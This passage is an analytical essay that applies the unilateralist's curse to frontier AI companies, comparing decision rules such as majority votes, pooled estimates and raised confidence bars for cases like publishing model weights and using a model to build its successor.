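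In an attack that 凤凰网 reproduces, Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Amodei intends his law only for frontier companies. But according to Sacks, a model bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress covers any AI model trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher. The bill also counts later training toward the total, so a start-up that adapted a large open model might need its own risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators.

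This is a good objection to the bill's wording, and legislators could answer it by raising the threshold or counting only the computing that a company does itself. It is a weaker objection to binding rules in general, because a voluntary norm also favors the leading companies if they write it themselves. A legislature at least has to hear from the people the rules would burden.

According to 凤凰网, Amodei argues that voluntary restraint is not enough and that the law must eventually enforce the rules, because one company that abandons its safeguards can endanger the public even if most others are careful. Lotz reports that he wants any federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on this, and also agrees that complying with the law should not protect companies from lawsuits over the harm they cause.

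Amodei defends taking unilateral steps before a law exists by appealing to what he calls a "race to the top." When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few of these conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

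The September exchange is the best evidence for this view. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators the day Anthropic made it, and by the end of the month six companies had signed an accord that asked for independent outside checks. Pressure from the July incident and the White House may explain part of this. The accord also does not require giving auditors the access that Anthropic gave METR. Still, the practice probably would not have spread so quickly if no company had gone first.

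Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy also requires it to stay near the front, which pushes others to race toward superintelligence. If even the most responsible company's practices are badly inadequate, as he believes, the result is a faster race without sufficient safety measures. Amodei acknowledges that a company can also influence others from behind, though less strongly. This weakens the case for staying in front but not the case for unilateral restraint, since a company in second place can also adopt a waiting period.

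Under the principle of conformity, a company needs no vote or mandate to slow its own work, because doing so imposes no risky step on anyone. It does need a mandate to write a rule for its competitors, and AI companies have no good claim to one. Much of the dispute confuses these two decisions. A company that speeds up also needs a mandate, because if its faster research forces rivals to take less care, it has changed the pace for everybody. At present, it can do this without asking anyone.

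## The three forms compared on the same cases

The three forms of the principle produce four workable rules, which the table compares for five actors. Collective deliberation produces pooling when it ends in one shared estimate. Epistemic deference produces pooling when companies exchange honest estimates, and the raised bar when they don't communicate. The other two rules, an appointed decider and a majority vote, are norms of restraint.

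| Rule | Harmful step (−1) goes ahead | Good step (+1) goes ahead | Average gain per step | Harmful step, errors correlated at 0.5 | Harmful step, everyone biased by +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own estimate | 58% | over 99% | 0.21 | 41% | 84% |
| One appointed decider | 16% | 84% | 0.28 | 16% | 31% |
| Raised bar of 1.13 | 8% | 95% | 0.33 | 12% | 23% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% | 0.35 | 11% | 17% |
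| Pooled estimate | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0.36 | 10% | 13% |

The average gain uses the same spread of true values as before, and perfect knowledge could achieve at most 0.40. With correlated errors, the raised bar falls to 0.81, its new best level.

From the appointed decider downward, each rule stops more harmful steps and lets more good steps through than the one above it. The ranking of these four therefore doesn't depend on how common harmful steps are, though the case for having any rule does. If good and harmful steps are equally large, acting on one's own estimate beats an appointed decider once good steps outnumber harmful ones by about 2.6 to 1. It beats the raised bar at about 10 to 1, the majority vote at 18 to 1, and pooling at 45 to 1. These ratios assume that the actors leave their rules unchanged, but actors who knew that most steps were good would relax the rules and do better.

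The raised bar secures about four-fifths of the improvement that pooling offers. An appointed decider secures slightly less than half, unless the group can pick someone with unusually good judgment. Bostrom and colleagues observe that these two rules, which need no communication, achieve results close to those of rules that do, which is true of the raised bar but not of a decider with ordinary judgment.

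The advantage of communication shrinks further when errors are correlated. The raised bar, the vote and the pooled estimate then differ by only two percentage points, too little to justify much effort or disclosure. A shared commercial bias widens the differences again, but it also makes all three worse. AI companies probably have both problems, so accuracy alone is a weak reason to choose among the three, and what each rule requires of a company matters more.

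A large group needs a rule even if its members have good judgment. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* imagines ten organizations that campaign against the mistreatment of AI systems, each with a 90% chance of judging a tricky intervention correctly. If they err independently and act separately, there is a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead with a harmful intervention. The chance that a majority would approve it is below 0.02%.

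### When some companies do not comply

These figures assume that everyone follows the rule. If one of the five acts on its own estimate instead, it takes the step worth −1 in 16% of cases, and the other four cannot bring the risk below that. With two such holdouts, the minimum risk is 29%.

| What the other companies do | No holdout | One holdout | Two holdouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it to one appointed decider | 16% | 29% | 40% |
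| Use the raised bar of 1.13 | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| Obey a majority vote of all five | 3% | 17% | 29% |
| Pool their own estimates | 1.3% | 18% | 32% |
| Never take the step | 0% | 16% | 29% |

If one company doesn't comply, most of the difference in safety between the rules disappears. Pooling is more than six times as safe as the raised bar when everyone complies, but only slightly safer with one holdout. A holdout is also unlikely to be a typical company. If it overrates the step by half a typical error, the minimum rises from 16% to 31%.

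Each company's compliance still matters. Under a majority vote, the first company to defect raises the risk by 14 percentage points, the second by 12, and the fifth by 8. But complying may be very expensive for a company, because the one that defects gets the customers.

Holdouts weaken the case for epistemic deference less than the case for the other two forms, because a company corrects its estimate to avoid a mistake, not in return for anything. A known holdout even strengthens the case for caution, because its inaction is stronger evidence of harm than the inaction of a company using the raised bar. The best bar for the remaining four therefore rises from 1.13 to about 1.4, and the overall risk falls from 21% to 18%.

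Collective deliberation can still use a holdout's evidence. If the holdout honestly shares its estimate and then ignores the result, the risk is about 16%, compared with 18% if the other four pool their estimates without it. But the holdout learns from the discussion too, which is a serious drawback if the others would have to reveal a dangerous technique.

A norm of restraint loses the most force, because the argument from fairness weakens once a holdout profits from the others' restraint. The others then follow the norm mainly to keep the public safe, and they could reasonably make that sacrifice for a while as they press for enforcement.

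### How people behave in experiments

People hold back in unilateralist situations, but usually too little. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants in total, and three supplementary ones with 847 more. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and laypeople played economic games. In every case, the people who could impose an event on everyone shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would serve it.

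People often imposed an event that looked only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. But they also avoided sole responsibility for an unexpectedly bad outcome, and sometimes declined to impose an event that looked desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people imposed events too often.

The game in the fifth experiment measures the error most directly. One of two boxes, A or B, contains a prize for the whole group. The group must open box B if at least one member chooses it, and otherwise opens box A. Each member receives a private signal that points to one box and has a stated chance of being right, from 51% to 100%. Before seeing the signal, each member decides how strong it would have to be to justify choosing B.

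In *Unilateralist*, Baldava rebuilt this game as a simulation in 2025, with formulas fitted to the experiment's data. In a group of three, people required a signal of about 76% on average, close to the best level for players who all reason correctly, which is about 75%. In a group of fifty, people required only slightly more, 77%, although the best level rises to about 97%.

By these formulas, when the prize is in box A, a group of three opens box B about 21% of the time and a group of fifty about 97% of the time. If everyone used the best level, these rates would fall to about 18% and 6%.

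Higher stakes helped a little. Increasing the prize from one cent to a dollar raised the required signal by 4.4 points. That was enough to make a group of three slightly too cautious, but a group of fifty would still wrongly open box B about 93% of the time. This matches Lewis and colleagues' conclusion that fear of responsibility reduces the error when only a few people can impose the event and they know a lot is at stake. According to Baldava, one of the main remedies Lewis and colleagues suggest is to limit how many people can impose it.

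A vote may weaken that fear. In *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual*, El Zein and Bahrami (2020) ran two online experiments, with 125 and 496 participants. In each round, people decided whether to choose between two lotteries alone or as one of five voters. After choosing alone and getting a bad outcome, they were more likely to join the group. When they voted, the outcomes and regret they could expect influenced their choices less than when they chose alone.

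The other four votes came from recordings of earlier participants, so the experiments show how voting changes an individual's choice, not how real groups deliberate. About half of the people also almost always made the same choice between playing alone and joining the group. Even so, a company that would hesitate to release a dangerous model on its own might vote more casually for a rival's release. If voting raised every company's estimate by half a typical error, a majority would approve the harmful step 17% of the time instead of 3%. That would still be much safer than each company acting on its own estimate.

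Experiments with online volunteers playing for a dollar cannot show how often AI companies make this mistake. A company has specialists, lawyers and a board, and may take weeks over a decision that a participant makes in seconds. It also earns money from going ahead, an incentive the experimenters deliberately left out of the games. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites jury experiments by Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000), in which individuals adjusted their votes sensibly to a unanimity rule but theory predicted the groups' verdicts less accurately. Organizations may therefore do better or worse than the people in them.

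The experiments show that people fall into the curse without greed or bad intentions, and the scenario studies suggest that professional training doesn't prevent it. The result most relevant to companies is probably that participants didn't adjust for the size of their group. Staff who study a model closely have little reason to think about how many other companies could release something similar. A written procedure that requires them to count those companies would address this.

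### Publishing weights that four rivals have kept back

Suppose five labs have about equally capable models, and four of them offer theirs only through their own services. The fifth wants to publish its model's weights and estimates the value of doing so at +1. With the prior used earlier, it is 76% confident that publication would do more good than harm, so it would publish if it acted on its own estimate.

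Under collective deliberation, the lab would send its test results and its argument for publication to the four rivals and ask for theirs. One of them might have found that users can easily remove the safeguards, or might have no safety objection. If all four valued publication at −0.5, the lab should hold back, as in the earlier example. To limit the antitrust risk, the companies would exchange evidence and then decide separately.

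Epistemic deference requires the lab to work out which rivals held back because they judged publication harmful, and which because they sell access and don't want to give the model away. If one of the four rivals judged publication harmful and the other three had business reasons, the lab needs to be about 72% confident before it publishes. If two judged it harmful, the lab needs 88%, and if all four did, 99%. At 76%, the lab should publish only if at most one rival judged publication harmful.

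If the lab cannot find out the reasons, it can use the standard bar for five companies, which is 79%, but it narrowly misses that too. That figure is based on the assumption that its rivals applied the same bar, so it is too low if they simply followed their own estimates.

Under a majority vote, the lab would need the support of two of its four rivals. A company that sells access to its model might still think it would be good for the world if another lab published its weights, so the lab should not count its rivals' decisions to keep their own weights private as votes against. But a free model would take customers from all four, so the vote should include neutral voters.

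| | Collective deliberation | Epistemic deference | Norm of restraint (a vote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the lab know? | Its own evidence and its rivals' | How many others could publish, and why they haven't | Who may vote, and the result |
| Whom must it contact? | The four rivals, or an intermediary they trust | Nobody, though it helps to ask for reasons | The four rivals and any neutral voters |
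| What must it give up? | Some secrecy about its safety tests | Publication, if its confidence is too low | The final decision |
| How long must it wait? | A few weeks | Until new evidence raises its confidence enough | Until the vote, and longer if it loses |
| Could an outsider check? | Whether the exchange took place, but not whether anyone listened | Only if the lab announced its count and bar beforehand | Yes, because published weights are visible to all |

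During the wait, the lab can offer the model through its own service as a trial.

### Using a new model to build the next one

In the second case, a lab has trained a model that would speed up its research, and wants to use it to help train the next model. The lab cannot see whether its rivals have a similar model or what they do with it. This lab also values the step at +1 and is 76% confident.

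The developer has to consider whether the model might cause a serious accident and whether the faster research would push the whole industry to move too quickly.

The lab can use the raised bar for the accident, since it only has to guess how many labs could cause a similar one. If two labs and ten labs are equally likely, it needs the 78% confidence calculated earlier. If it is only 76% confident, it should improve its monitoring or run a more limited experiment first. The bar doesn't help with the general pace of research, which no single lab decides.

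Collective deliberation could address both questions, but the lab's evidence might also help rivals speed up. The lab would do better to show it to an outside evaluator that also works with other labs. METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic took about eleven weeks. That is too long to start over for each model at a lab that trains new ones every few months, so the evaluator would need continuing access.

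A vote is impractical when the lab doesn't know who the other voters are. A fixed waiting period is easier to follow, because the lab can obey it without seeing its rivals or agreeing with the rule. But waiting alone doesn't lift the curse, because the most optimistic lab can still go ahead when the period ends.

The wait helps only if the labs learn something in the meantime or somebody else has to approve the next step. If further tests halved each lab's typical error, the chance that at least one of five takes a step worth −1 would fall from 58% to 11%. Halving the error takes about four times as much independent evidence, which is a lot to gather in a few weeks.

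| | Collective deliberation | Epistemic deference | Norm of restraint (a fixed wait) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the lab know? | The speed-up and safety record at several labs | Roughly how many labs could cause the same accident, and how accurate its own judgments are | Which models the rule covers, and for how long |
| Whom must it contact? | An evaluator with access to several labs | Nobody | Nobody, once the labs have agreed on the rule |
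| What must it give up? | Trade secrets, at least to the evaluator | The experiment, if its confidence is too low | Some research speed with each new model |
| How long must it wait? | About eleven weeks for a first review, then less | Until new evidence raises its confidence enough | 14 to 90 days, on the figures proposed in 2026 |
| Could an outsider check? | The evaluator could; the public would see only its conclusions | Hardly, because the estimate and the experiment are both internal | Only with access to the lab's usage records |

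Holdouts are also more dangerous when their decisions are hidden. Everyone knows a rival has stopped complying when it publishes weights, but not when it quietly uses a new model for its own research. Because the others can't see this, they may keep accepting the disadvantages of waiting after a rival has stopped. They may also wrongly suspect a rival that is still waiting, and abandon the rule themselves.

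### Choosing a rule to suit the circumstances

Under the combined norm that Bostrom and colleagues suggest, actors would defer to an institution, hold a real vote or imagine one. The choice would depend on existing laws and conventions, how well the actors can communicate and coordinate, and the effort and expense of doing so.

A company could apply these rules in order, starting with the one that leaves least to its own judgment. If a law or shared institution would remove the unilateralist's curse once everyone obeyed it, the company follows that. If there is none, but the companies can identify and talk to each other, they hold a vote. If they cannot, each imagines one. But an imagined vote does little to restrain a company that expects the others to share its optimism, so the raised bar is a better last resort. The bar is borrowed from epistemic deference, and the company would treat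 it as binding.

In the first case, no shared institution decides whether the lab may publish, but the five companies know each other and can talk. They should exchange evidence first, then vote if they still disagree. In the earlier example, where five companies share everything and still disagree somewhat, a majority vote reduces the chance of the harmful step from 22% to about 3%.

In the model, voting without an exchange works about as well. The exchange is still worth having because it can expose a flawed test that all five relied on, which a vote cannot do.

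The companies don't all have to follow the same form. If three of the five obey a vote among themselves and the other two each use the raised bar, the harmful step goes ahead about 10% of the time. That is worse than if all five voted, but much better than if the other two followed no rule. A lab whose rivals refuse to vote can still help prevent the harmful step by using the bar.

A combined rule has a weakness that a single rule lacks, because the lab decides which part applies. A lab that expects to lose a vote may be too quick to conclude that consulting its rivals would take too long. It should therefore set and publish the conditions in advance. For instance, it could promise to accept a vote if at least three rivals agree within two weeks to take part, and otherwise to publish only if an outside evaluator finds that its confidence exceeds the bar.

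In the second case, the lab has neither an institution to defer to nor a known group of voters. It can still use the raised bar for the risk of an accident and, if enough other labs have announced waiting periods, a fixed wait for the pace of research. The lab could set its wait at the median of the announced periods, use the time for tests, and have an evaluator confirm that it waited.

Armstrong expected the curse to matter most for poorly regulated new technologies like this one. The lab has to rely on its own judgment where judging is hardest and an error could do the most damage. Once several labs admit the same evaluator, the evaluator could compare their evidence and tell each lab whether its estimate is unusually optimistic. If a government later gained the power to approve or refuse such work, the lab would follow the government's decision instead of applying its own bar.
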